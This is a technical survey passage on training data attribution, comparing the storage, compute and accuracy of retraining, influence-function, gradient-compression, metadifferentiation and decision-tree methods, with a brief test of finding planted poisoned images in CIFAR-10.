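The influence function's entry assumes that the Hessian is never stored in full. For a model with 10 million parameters, that matrix would take up 400 TB at 4 bytes per element. Koh and Liang instead estimate the product $H^{-1}g_q$, where $g_q$ is the query gradient, in time proportional to $np$. Each query needs its own estimate.

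### A budget for 50,000 examples

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples and the model has 10 million parameters. At 4 bytes per parameter, one copy of the model takes 40 MB. For subset averaging, let $K$ be 4,000.

| Method | What the analyst keeps | Storage | Training runs | Work for a new query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 50,001 models | 2 TB | 50,001 | 50,001 forward passes |
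| Subset averaging | 4,000 models | 160 GB | 4,000 | 4,000 forward passes |
| TracIn | 10 checkpoints | 400 MB | 1 | about 500,000 gradients |
| Influence function | final model | 40 MB | 1 | estimating $H^{-1}g_q$, then 50,000 gradients |
| Subset averaging, queries known in advance | masks and outputs | 185 MB | 4,000 | 4,000 new training runs |

The leave-one-out row is based on one run per example, which is far too few to separate most effects from seed noise. Shapley values need too many runs to include in the table. Even the sampled version could take up to $n^2$ runs, or 2.5 billion, and storing all the models would take 100 petabytes.

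If the queries are known before training starts, an analyst needs to keep only the inclusion masks and the model outputs, as in the last row. Each model can be deleted as soon as it has processed the queries. Each mask has 50,000 bits, so 4,000 masks take 25 MB. Recording one 4-byte output per model for each of 10,000 queries takes 160 MB. The scores for every pair of training example and query would take 2 GB, so it makes sense to store the masks and outputs and compute scores on demand.

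An analyst who deletes the models to save storage has to repeat all 4,000 training runs to handle a new query, because the masks record only which examples each model saw. The same problem arises if the analyst recorded only whether each answer was right and later wants the margin. Keeping a random tenth of the models takes 16 GB and still allows new queries, but the sampling error is about three times as large.

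### When the upfront cost pays off

Hammoudeh and Lowd report that computing $H^{-1}g_q$ can take several hours for a single query on a deep network, and conclude that retraining may be faster overall when there are many queries. The break-even number of queries is the total retraining time divided by the time an influence function takes per query. Ilyas and colleagues take 17 seconds to train each CIFAR-10 network, so 4,000 runs take 19 hours on one graphics processor. If an influence function took three hours per query, retraining would be faster overall after seven queries. If it took one minute, the break-even number would be about 1,100, which is still far fewer than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

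Repeated retraining is most practical for small models. If one training run takes a day, 4,000 runs take about 11 years on a single processor. A thousand processors could finish them in four days, but the analyst would still pay for 11 years of computing. Gradient calculations can also run in parallel, so a large cluster gives retraining no particular advantage over them.

All of this assumes that the influence function is computed from scratch for each query. Newer gradient methods compute the training gradients once and store them, so they also need a lot of computation up front and little for each query.

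### Storing gradients instead of models

Each training example's gradient is as large as the model, so storing the 50,000 training gradients in the budget above would take 2 TB, the same as storing the leave-one-out models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) puts the storage for 10,000 training gradients at about 140 TB, even at 2 bytes per entry. Storing gradients is therefore practical only if they are compressed.

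LoGRA's main delay is reading its compressed gradients back from disk. In one test by Li and colleagues on GPT2-small, LoGRA took 211 seconds to answer a batch of queries and spent 96 per cent of that time loading gradients.

LoRIF makes two further reductions. First, it factors each layer's compressed gradient into as little as one column and one row. One layer of GPT2-small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Shrinking each dimension by a factor of 8 leaves a matrix of 96 by 384, or 36,864 numbers, whereas one column and one row contain 480. Second, LoRIF keeps only the most important directions of the approximate Hessian. If each dimension shrinks by a factor of only 4, the full approximate Hessian for this layer takes more than 80 GB, whereas 4,096 directions would take about 2.4 GB.

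With the same initial compression as LoGRA, the first reduction cut the 211 seconds to 11, and adding the second cut them to 7. But factoring also lowers accuracy, and the milder initial compression that makes up for it uses some of the space saved. A fair comparison therefore has to include accuracy:

| Model and queries | Method | Accuracy | Storage (GiB) | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
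| GPT2-small, 487 queries | EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| | LoGRA, large | 0.312 | 574.9 | 211 s |
| | LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511.0 | 287 s |
| | LoGRA, medium | 0.214 | 143.7 | 56 s |
| | LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 16.6 | 26 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, 1,000 queries | LoGRA | 0.546% | 1,638.6 | 782 s |
| | LoRIF, small | 0.495% | 80.9 | 36 s |
| | LoRIF, large | 0.986% | 647.4 | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, 1,000 queries | LoGRA | 0.177% | 1,815.1 | 1,088 s |
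| | LoRIF, small | 0.262% | 333.7 | 223 s |
| | LoRIF, large | 0.391% | 1,334.7 | 844 s |

Li and colleagues measured accuracy for GPT2-small with the LDS. Retraining the larger models many times would take too much computing, so for those they took one further training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. This test is weaker because it doesn't remove any training examples.

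LoRIF's advantage over LoGRA depends on how much accuracy the analyst wants. On OLMo-3-7B, it came close to LoGRA's result with a twentieth of the storage and time. At the high end of the accuracy range on GPT2-small, it was more accurate than LoGRA but slower, and it saved only 11 per cent of the storage. EK-FAC had the highest LDS. It stored very little because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries, which took 20 hours, or about two and a half minutes per query.

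*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reduces storage further. Its method, EOGP, projects each training gradient onto the directions that best preserve influence scores, then stores only the sign of each coordinate and, for each layer, the coordinates' average size. A sign takes one bit and a half-precision number takes 16, so the same space holds about 16 times as many coordinates. The query gradient stays at full precision.

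On GPT-2, EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoGRA, LoRIF and another compression method, GraSS, had with 1,536 KB. At 96 KB per example, an index of 50,000 examples takes 4.8 GB. Keeping 4,000 retrained copies of GPT-2 for subset averaging would take about 2 TB.

For a model with 32 billion parameters, EOGP stores 115.6 KB per example instead of a 62.4 GB gradient. These figures exclude the projection matrices that all the examples share, which take about 1 GB for each of the model's linear layers. The size of the stored examples implies 448 such layers, so the matrices take roughly 450 GB in total, regardless of the size of the dataset. A million stored examples take 116 GB, so the matrices account for most of the storage until the dataset reaches about four million examples.

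### The remaining cost of one gradient per example

Compression makes stored gradients smaller, but they still have to be computed. Li and colleagues took 68 to 72 hours on one H200 graphics processor to build a LoRIF index for OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. For Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million examples, they took 186 to 200 hours on two. LoGRA took 68 and 180 hours respectively, so LoRIF adds little preparation time. In the larger OLMo configuration, LoRIF's faster queries made up for its four extra hours after 47 batches of 1,000 queries. On a newer processor, the B200, EOGP took 0.247 seconds per example for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.278 for LoGRA.

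Li and colleagues tested the larger models only on fine-tuning data, and pretraining data would be much harder to process. They cut the OLMo examples to at most 1,024 tokens, so at the same speed a trillion tokens would take at least 3.4 years on one processor. The smaller LoRIF index would grow to about 39 TB. A large laboratory could do this because the work divides easily among processors, but it would need far more storage than the zero listed in the first table. Dagli and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared STRIDE with LoGRA on pretraining data. For their 1.38-billion-parameter model, they did not run LoGRA to completion but estimated its running time from the examples it had processed.

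Better software also reduces computation and storage without changing the scores. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can represent a layer's gradient by two factors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output, much as For-Value does for the last layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient of 16.8 million numbers, but for a text of 512 tokens the two factors contain only 4.2 million. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the factors are larger than the gradient. Dot products computed from the factors also become slow for long texts, because the number of token pairs grows quickly. For each layer, the library estimates how many operations each form needs and uses the one that needs fewer. On average it processed 3.2 times as many examples per second as the fastest competing library, and it ran on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 processors.

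### Checking scores without repeating the work

A company might pay people for their data according to attribution scores that only the company has the computing power to calculate. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, NeurIPS, 2025) gives a protocol for checking such scores with far fewer training runs than calculating them takes. In the protocol, a "prover" calculates the scores and a "verifier" checks them.

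The protocol uses the scores as the coefficients of a linear datamodel and measures their quality by the datamodel's mean squared error over random subsets. The verifier could estimate this error by training some models, but would not know how close it was to the lowest error that any linear datamodel could achieve. If the error were 0.22, the lowest possible might also be 0.22, or it might be 0.022.

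In the three-example case, with an inclusion rate of 0.7, the best linear scores have an error of 0.028. If a prover halved every score to halve the payments, and adjusted the intercept to match, the error would rise only to 0.036. A verifier who saw that figure alone would have no reason to object.

What the verifier needs is the lowest error that any linear scores could reach. Saunshi and colleagues' comparison of models trained on overlapping subsets estimates this without finding the best scores. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable gap between the submitted scores' error and the lowest possible error, and let $\delta$ be the acceptable probability that the check fails. The estimate takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ training runs. A verifier could do them all alone, but the protocol passes most of the work to the prover:

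1. The verifier draws on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^3$ random subsets, chooses a seed for each, and sends the list to the prover. The verifier also secretly picks on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ of them for spot checks.
2. The prover trains a model on every subset with the given seed, and returns the models along with the attribution scores.
3. The verifier repeats the runs chosen for spot checks and rejects the scores if any model differs from the one the prover sent.
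4. If the spot checks pass, the verifier uses the prover's models to estimate the lowest possible error. The verifier then trains on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ models on fresh subsets to measure the error of the submitted scores, and accepts them if it exceeds the lowest possible error by no more than $\varepsilon/2$.

The spot checks work because the prover doesn't know which runs the verifier will repeat. If the verifier repeats a tenth of them, a prover who faked 50 models would go undetected with probability about $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. A prover who faked only a few might go undetected, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that so few false models barely change the estimate of the lowest error. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

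The verifier therefore needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ training runs, regardless of the dataset's size. Ignoring $\delta$ and constant factors, which the paper does not specify, that is 100 runs for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The prover needs 1,000 and 1,000,000 extra runs, respectively. The verifier can use the same runs to check scores for many queries, and the number of runs needed grows only slowly with the number of queries.

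These counts rule out the largest models, because a verifier who lacks the computing power for one training run cannot do a hundred. The verifier also needs the training data and the prover's models, which at 40 MB each would take up 40 GB for 1,000 runs. Exact comparison may fail, since graphics processors can produce slightly different models from the same data and seed. In that case, Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing outputs or losses within a tolerance.

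An honest prover can fail the check by using too few runs. With $n$ training examples and $K$ runs, sampling errors in subset-averaged scores add about $n/K$ times the output's variance to the squared error of the predictions. For 50,000 examples and 4,000 runs, that is 12.5 times the variance, so these scores would almost certainly fail the check, although the largest may be quite accurate. The prover would need many more runs, or a method such as the lasso that removes most of the noise.

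The bigger problem for someone selling data is that $\varepsilon$ limits only the combined error of all the scores. At an inclusion rate of 0.5, changing one score by $d$ adds $d^2/4$ to the mean squared error. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the prover could misstate one person's score by up to 0.2 and stay within the tolerance. Few examples have a true effect that large, so a seller with one record could lose the whole payment without the verifier noticing.

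## How accurate the rankings are on neural networks

Most of the accuracy figures so far are linear datamodeling scores, which compare a method's predictions with the outputs of retrained models. Those outputs depend on both the random seed and the data, so even perfect predictions would not match them exactly. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates how much this lowers the score and shows how to correct for it with few extra training runs.

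### How seed noise shrinks the score

Suppose that an evaluator trains $R$ models with different seeds on each random subset and averages their outputs on the query. The average still contains some seed noise. Let $\lambda$ be the variance in output between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. The noise is unrelated to the attribution scores, so it does not change their covariance with the outputs. But it does add to the variance of the outputs, which is in the denominator of a correlation. As a result,

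$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

This formula is for the Pearson correlation. The LDS uses ranks, but it shrinks in almost the same way when predictions and outputs are roughly jointly normal. Using this assumption, Vary and colleagues predicted the gap between the two correlations to within 0.006 on average.

$\lambda$ was measured on three tasks, with models trained on random halves of the data. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and WikiText-2 is a set of Wikipedia articles.

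| Task and model | Subsets × seeds | Median $\lambda$ | True correlation left with one seed | With five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 × 40 | 3.43 | 47.5% | 77% |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 × 20 | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 400 × 20 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

The language models have less seed noise, probably because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters. The image classifiers start from scratch.

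With one seed per subset, a perfect method would therefore get a correlation of less than 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The noise shrinks every method's correlation on a given query by the same factor when the methods are tested on the same retrained models, so it matters little for comparisons within a study. It matters much more when comparing studies that used different numbers of seeds. On this CIFAR-10 task, a measured correlation of 0.30 implies a true correlation of about 0.63 if the evaluator used one seed per subset, but only 0.39 if they used five.

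Evaluators usually reduce the noise by averaging several retrainings per subset, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) does, but this adds to an already large amount of computation. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), such tests take hundreds or even thousands of retrainings, which is too many for anyone who only wants to tune a method's settings.

Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it, which takes only two seeds per subset. Suppose the true correlation on CIFAR-10 is 0.50 and the choice of subset contributes a variance of 1. The two-seed averages then have a variance of $1+3.43/2=2.715$, and the measured correlation is about 0.30. They can estimate the noise variance, 1.715, from the spread between the two seeds on each subset, then multiply the measured correlation by $\sqrt{2.715}$ to recover 0.50.

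This correction can match the accuracy of the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. The saving grows with the precision required. According to the error bounds, halving the error takes four times as many runs with the correction and eight times as many with plain averaging.

Using too few subsets also lowers the LDS. With $M$ subsets, the expected error in a rank correlation $\rho$ is $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings that is usually closer to zero. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and the data are normal, $\tau$ is about 0.35, so the LDS is on average about 0.09 too low with 4 subsets and less than 0.005 too low with 100. Averaging over thousands of queries does not remove this error, because it usually has the same direction for each query. After correcting for the error, Vary and colleagues needed only 32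 subsets on CIFAR-10 to match the accuracy of 96 subsets.

The attribution scores also vary with the random seed, because they are computed from particular trained models. Averaging the scores over more models raises the LDS, so when one method uses a single model and another uses 100, the comparison partly reflects the number of models. Vary and colleagues could usually predict a large ensemble's LDS to within 0.008 from two of its members.

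### TRAK, EK-FAC, SOURCE and TracIn

Vary and colleagues tested their corrections on four gradient methods that appeared between 2020 and 2024. These methods are no longer state of the art, but newer work still uses them as baselines.

- **TracIn** (2020) is the standard gradient-tracking method.
- **TRAK** (2023) shrinks each gradient by random projection and computes an influence function from the result. It works best when averaged over many models, often trained on random halves of the data.
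- **EK-FAC** (2023) treats the Hessian as a separate block for each layer and factorises each block into small matrices that are easy to invert.
- **SOURCE** (2024) approximates differentiation through the whole training run. It divides the run into a few segments and takes a few checkpoints from each.

On WikiText-2, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.464 when Vary and colleagues averaged its scores over ten models and the outputs over five seeds. By the formula above, removing the remaining noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so seed noise explains little of the gap between EK-FAC and a perfect LDS.

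Vary and colleagues did not run subset averaging or a datamodel on the same retrained models, so their study does not show whether retraining methods would have done better. But their noise ratios allow a rough estimate. For subset averaging at an inclusion rate of 0.5, with $K$ runs on $n$ examples and one seed per run, the sampling errors in the scores limit the true correlation to about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{n}{K}(1+\lambda)}},$$

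if the effects of the examples add up perfectly.

| Training set | Runs | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 4,000 | 0.13 |
| | 50,000 | 0.43 |
| | 300,000 | 0.76 |
| WikiText-2, 4,656 passages | 4,000 | 0.62 |

On WikiText-2, subset averaging would need roughly 2,000 runs to match EK-FAC's result from ten models. With 4,000 runs it would probably do better, because adding runs keeps reducing its errors, while averaging more models doesn't remove the error from EK-FAC's approximations. On CIFAR-10, subset averaging would need tens of thousands of runs for a reasonably good score. A datamodel fitted with the lasso could do better than subset averaging with the same runs if only a few training examples matter for each query.

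### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid most of these approximations. They give each training example a weight $w_i$ in the loss, normally 1, and treat the query's final loss $f(w)$ as a function of all the weights. Their method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative of $f$ with respect to every weight, and predicts the effect of removing a group $S$ as

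$$f(\text{without }S)-f(\text{full data})\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

The standard influence function estimates the same derivative from the final model, on the assumption that training has reached a minimum. MAGIC instead works backwards through the training steps:

1. Start with the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step, and use the chain rule to find how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the query through that step.
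3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the parameters (and other optimiser values) before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

This needs the model's state at every training step, and saving every state would take too much storage. For $T$ training steps, MAGIC keeps on the order of $\log T$ states and recomputes the others as needed, which takes about $T+T\log T$ steps of work.

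Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the seed and data order, removed random groups of training examples and retrained. With 1 per cent of the data removed, MAGIC's average LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance on that model. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, whereas the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude.

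These scores are not comparable with the half-subset results above, or with Pan and colleagues' 0.130 for DAUNCE on CIFAR-10. Removing 1 per cent of the data is a much smaller change, and first-order approximations are most accurate for small changes. The fixed seed also sets $\lambda$ to zero. TRAK and EK-FAC may be at a disadvantage, since people normally use them to predict an average over seeds, but this test is about one particular model.

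MAGIC requires that the analyst can repeat the training run exactly, that every step is differentiable, and that the derivative changes smoothly with the weights. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

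MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as a training run. For one query on CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their computation once for all queries, so their total time becomes shorter than MAGIC's at between a few dozen and about a hundred queries.

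### Many queries with fewer backward passes

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for many queries by combining them. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can start from a weighted sum of the query gradients and return the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. For 500 queries, 50 passes return 50 such sums.

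The analyst then approximates each query's list of scores by the closest combination of the mixtures. Finding this combination requires the dot product of each mixture with the unknown list. A forward pass of differentiation through training computes this product for every query at once, without needing the list itself, so the method needs one forward pass for each backward pass.

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the mixtures. **MAGE** is designed to minimize the total squared error across the whole table of recovered scores. It combines queries along the main directions in which their gradients vary, so queries with large gradients count for more. **SPELL** is designed for a high LDS, which weights every query equally regardless of the scale of its scores. It therefore gives less weight to queries with large scores, estimating the scores' size from the passes already made.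 If MAGIC's own predictions are accurate, a query's LDS is then roughly the length of its recovered score vector divided by the length of the true one. Recovering a quarter of the squared length would give an LDS of about 0.5.

The table shows results for 500 queries. Chen and colleagues retrained 300 models for each removal fraction. They repeated the experiment with ten seeds for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and four seeds for a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories.

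| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.236 | 0.170 | 0.298 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.246 | 0.180 | 0.319 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.335 | 0.270 | 0.393 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.434 |
| Random mixtures | 100 | 0.357 | 0.272 | 0.454 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.454 | 0.371 | 0.545 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.909 | 0.778 | 0.995 |

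SPELL was the best of the options that needed less compute, but with a fifth of the passes it reached only about half of MAGIC's LDS. MAGE did worse than random mixtures on this measure, although with 100 passes its relative error on the CIFAR-10 score table was only 16 per cent. That error depends mostly on the queries with the largest scores, so it can be low even when MAGE does badly on many individual queries.

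### Retraining as a reference and as an estimate

These results suggest that methods based on retraining are not always the most accurate. Retraining with and without a chosen group of examples is still the reference, and Ilyas and Engstrom used it to show that MAGIC works. But subset averaging and datamodels estimate effects from a limited number of noisy runs instead of making that comparison for each group. For a smooth, differentiable model, MAGIC can predict the effects of small removals almost perfectly, using as much compute as three to five training runs.

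The two approaches estimate slightly different things, since subset averaging covers many seeds and MAGIC covers one. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over seeds would give the broader estimate too. MAGIC takes the equivalent of four training runs per query and seed, so ten queries and ten seeds would take 400, a tenth of the earlier figure of 4,000. With 1,000 queries and a single seed, MAGIC would take the full 4,000.

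Retraining compares better with approximations such as MAGIC when more of the training data is removed. MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when Chen and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the data instead of 1 per cent, and Ilyas and Engstrom saw it fall further at 20 per cent. On the stories it stayed above 0.99 at both 1 and 5 per cent, so how much data can be removed before the approximation becomes inaccurate depends on the task.

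### Whether the LDS favours methods fitted to random subsets

A linear datamodel learns to predict the results of training on random subsets, and the LDS measures how well a method predicts those results. The datamodel's high scores may therefore reflect this match between method and test more than general accuracy.

The three-example case shows how large this advantage can be. At an inclusion rate of 0.5, the best linear datamodel gives each duplicate a score of 0.4 and the distinct example a score of 0.2. Its predictions have a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the true outputs over random subsets. Even the exact leave-one-out effects, which are 0, 0 and 0.2, give predictions with a correlation of only 0.28.

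But the bias depends on how much data is removed. An LDS computed with 1 per cent removed favours derivative-based methods such as MAGIC, while one computed with half removed favours methods fitted to random halves of the data. An evaluator can reduce the problem by removing about as much data as the eventual user would.

Changing the size does not make the LDS measure interactions between examples. Heidari and colleagues note that the LDS assesses only additive scores, so it cannot distinguish two datamodels that give the same scores but predict different interactions. The evaluator has to test a nonlinear datamodel's predictions directly to credit it for those interactions.

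#### Removing one example

Tests on single examples don't assume that effects add up, but they have other problems. Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient methods with leave-one-out retraining on two small regression datasets and found almost no correlation. One was a concrete-strength dataset on which Mlodozeniec and colleagues' predictions had agreed well with seed-averaged retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiated through the whole training run, whereas the methods Wei and colleagues tested used only the final model, which may explain much of the difference in results.

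LoRIF scored slightly higher than LoGRA in Li and colleagues' leave-one-out test on GPT2-small, and it also had the higher LDS when both methods used their largest settings. But leave-one-out and LDS results differed sharply for Ma and Nyarko's method, so a good LDS is weak evidence that a method is accurate for single examples. None of these tests included subset averaging or a datamodel, so they do not show whether methods fitted to random subsets lose their advantage when one example is removed.

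#### Removing the top-ranked group

The best evidence against the objection comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who searched for small groups of training examples whose removal would change a prediction. Although they had fitted their datamodels to random halves of the data, the datamodels identified much smaller groups than the other methods did. Those other methods date from 2022 or earlier, so the experiment does not show how datamodels would compare with MAGIC.

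Zhang and colleagues, in their study of limited access, call this kind of experiment a brittleness test and define it by the number of top-ranked examples that must be removed before a prediction flips. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, ran a version with newer gradient methods. For queries that a model had classified correctly, they removed groups of training examples with the query's label, retrained from scratch, and counted how many queries the new models misclassified.

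Their own methods, InfoLoss and InfoGain, score a group of training examples by how much it reduces uncertainty about the query, using an approximation of the trained network. InfoLoss measures how much the uncertainty rises when the group is missing from the full dataset, and InfoGain measures how much it falls when the group is the only data. Both methods build the group one example at a time. A near-copy of an example already in the group adds little to InfoGain, but it can add more to InfoLoss than the first copy did, because each remaining copy matters more once another is gone.

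| Data and model | Queries | Which rankings flipped the most queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 100 | InfoLoss and InfoGain, then EK-FAC |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 100 | InfoLoss and InfoGain, with TRAK very close |
| RTE, BERT | 50 | EK-FAC for smaller groups, with InfoLoss and InfoGain competitive for larger ones |

RTE is a small set of sentence pairs, and for each pair the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The order of TRAK and EK-FAC changed with the task, so one benchmark is not enough to rank them. Tailor and colleagues also allowed only the final model, so TRAK could not average over several models, which it normally depends on. They tuned a noise setting for their own methods on held-out data.

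#### Finding a planted cause

They then tested the methods on errors with a known cause. They put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 50 CIFAR-10 training images from each class and changed the labels to the next class. The model learned to misclassify almost any image with the pattern. For 100 such test images, they counted how many of the 50 relevant training images each method ranked in its top 50.

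| Method | Share found |
|---|---|
| InfoLoss | 100% |
| Similarity of activations | 98.5% |
| InfoGain | 97.4% |
| EK-FAC | 5.8% |
| Random | 1.1% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.0% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |

TRAK did no better than chance here, although on CIFAR-10 it had nearly matched the best methods at finding images whose removal changes a prediction. One likely reason is that its scores are proportional to the model's error on each training example, and this model had probably fitted the planted images almost perfectly. InfoLoss and InfoGain do not use that error.

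The low scores may still be correct. The 50 images together caused the misclassification, but because the model learns the same pattern from all of them, removing one may change nothing, as with the duplicates. An analyst looking for poisoned data needs a method that finds the whole group, and in this test a simple similarity search did so almost perfectly.

A ranking that works for choosing which data to remove can also be a poor guide to which data to keep. When Tailor and colleagues trained new models on only 500 selected CIFAR-10 images, test accuracy was 35.3 per cent with InfoGain, 30.8 per cent with a random selection, 23.2 per cent with EK-FAC and 15.7 per cent with TRAK. Much of the shortfall for EK-FAC and TRAK came from selecting too many images from some classes. InfoLoss, which was good at finding images to remove, also did much worse than InfoGain.

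### Further training when only the final model is available

All the tests above assume that the evaluator can repeat the original training. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't, and so can't measure what an example contributed during training. Wei and colleagues therefore use further training as the reference instead of retraining, and measure how sensitive the finished model is to the example.

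This reference also gives the gradient methods a clearer justification. Let $G$ be the gradient of the total training loss at the finished model, and suppose that further training changes the parameters only slightly. If we approximate the loss by a straight line and add a penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}$ times the squared size of the change, the best change is $-G/\mu$. Leaving out $z_i$ removes its gradient $g_i$ from $G$, so the two runs end up $g_i/\mu$ apart. With $g_q$ as the query gradient, the difference in the query's loss is about

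$$\frac{1}{\mu}\,g_q^\top g_i.$$

This is TracIn's score at a single checkpoint, apart from the constant. If we also include the curvature of the loss, the score becomes $g_q^\top(H+\mu I)^{-1}g_i$, which is an influence function with a small constant $\mu$ added to the diagonal of $H$, the Hessian of the total loss. The derivation does not assume that the loss is convex. The full version also works when training stopped short of a minimum, but it then contains an extra term that existing methods leave out.

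Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of estimate on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. They measured the effects of removing single examples, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 for each of the others, using 100 seeds, and compared these effects with the estimated scores by cosine similarity. To make the effects less sensitive to batch order, they simulated each removal by keeping the example in the data and subtracting a small multiple of its loss at every training step. For BERT on SST-2 alone, this took about 1,000 GPU hours.

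Gradient dot products were at first among the methods that agreed most closely with the reference, but their agreement declined with further training. Agreement lasted longer for influence functions but never reached the peak of the first-order methods. On CIFAR-10 and SST-2, agreement was much lower for every method. Averaging over more seeds improved agreement, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20, so a version of the reference that needs less compute is possible.

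Wei and colleagues also checked whether further training itself gives useful scores. They flipped the labels of 20 per cent of the examples they scored, then measured how well the scores separated wrong labels from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They got 0.995 on SST-2, but only 0.758 and 0.627 on their two tabular classification datasets.

The gradient scores had almost no correlation with retraining on the two regression datasets, but the same scores could agree closely with further training. Their accuracy therefore depends on which of the two is used as the reference. Retraining is the better reference for someone who wants to know what would have happened without a record. Further training suits someone who has to work with a finished model, but its results should not be read as evidence of what the record contributed.

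Unlike retraining, further training also requires choosing how long to continue, and Wei and colleagues leave that choice open. The effect of one example may be too small to measure after a few steps, but after many steps the model is no longer the one the user asked about. The choice can also change which method looks best, since dot products do well after a short run and influence functions do better after a long one.

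## Decision trees and the range of other model families

Influence functions, TracIn and MAGIC differentiate a model's output with respect to its parameters. This does not work for a decision tree, because the choice of split at each node has no derivative. Leave-one-out and subset averaging need no derivatives, so they work on trees unchanged. Gradient-boosted trees have long been a standard choice for tabular data, which makes them a good test of whether a model-agnostic method is worth its extra training runs.

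### How one removal can change a tree

A decision tree sends each input through a series of splits, such as whether income is above 30,000, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient boosting starts from a constant prediction and adds trees one at a time, each of which corrects part of the remaining error. The value of a leaf is

$$\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i h_i+\lambda},$$

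where the sums cover the training examples in the leaf. Here $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the first and second derivatives of an example's loss with respect to the model's current output, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant. With squared error and no regularisation, this is the average remaining error in the leaf multiplied by $\eta$.

In *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) observe that when the data change slightly, leaf values shift smoothly, but a split either stays where it is or jumps.

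Suppose five training examples have inputs 1 to 5 and targets 0, 0, 5.2, 10 and 10. A tree with a single split has the lowest squared error when it splits between 2 and 3. A query at 3.1 falls in the right-hand leaf, so the prediction is the average of 5.2, 10 and 10, which is 8.4. If the example at 1 is removed, the best split is between 3 and 4. The query now shares a leaf with the examples at 2 and 3, and the prediction drops to 2.6, even though the removed example was not in the query's original leaf.

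| Inputs left out | Prediction after retraining | Prediction if the split stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 4 and 5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

### LeafRefit, LeafInfluence, BoostIn and TREX

Sharchilev and colleagues assume that removing an example leaves every split unchanged. Their first method, LeafRefit, recalculates all the leaf values without the example. This avoids searching for new splits but still takes a lot of computation, because changing the first tree's leaf values changes the errors that the second tree corrects, and so on through the later trees.

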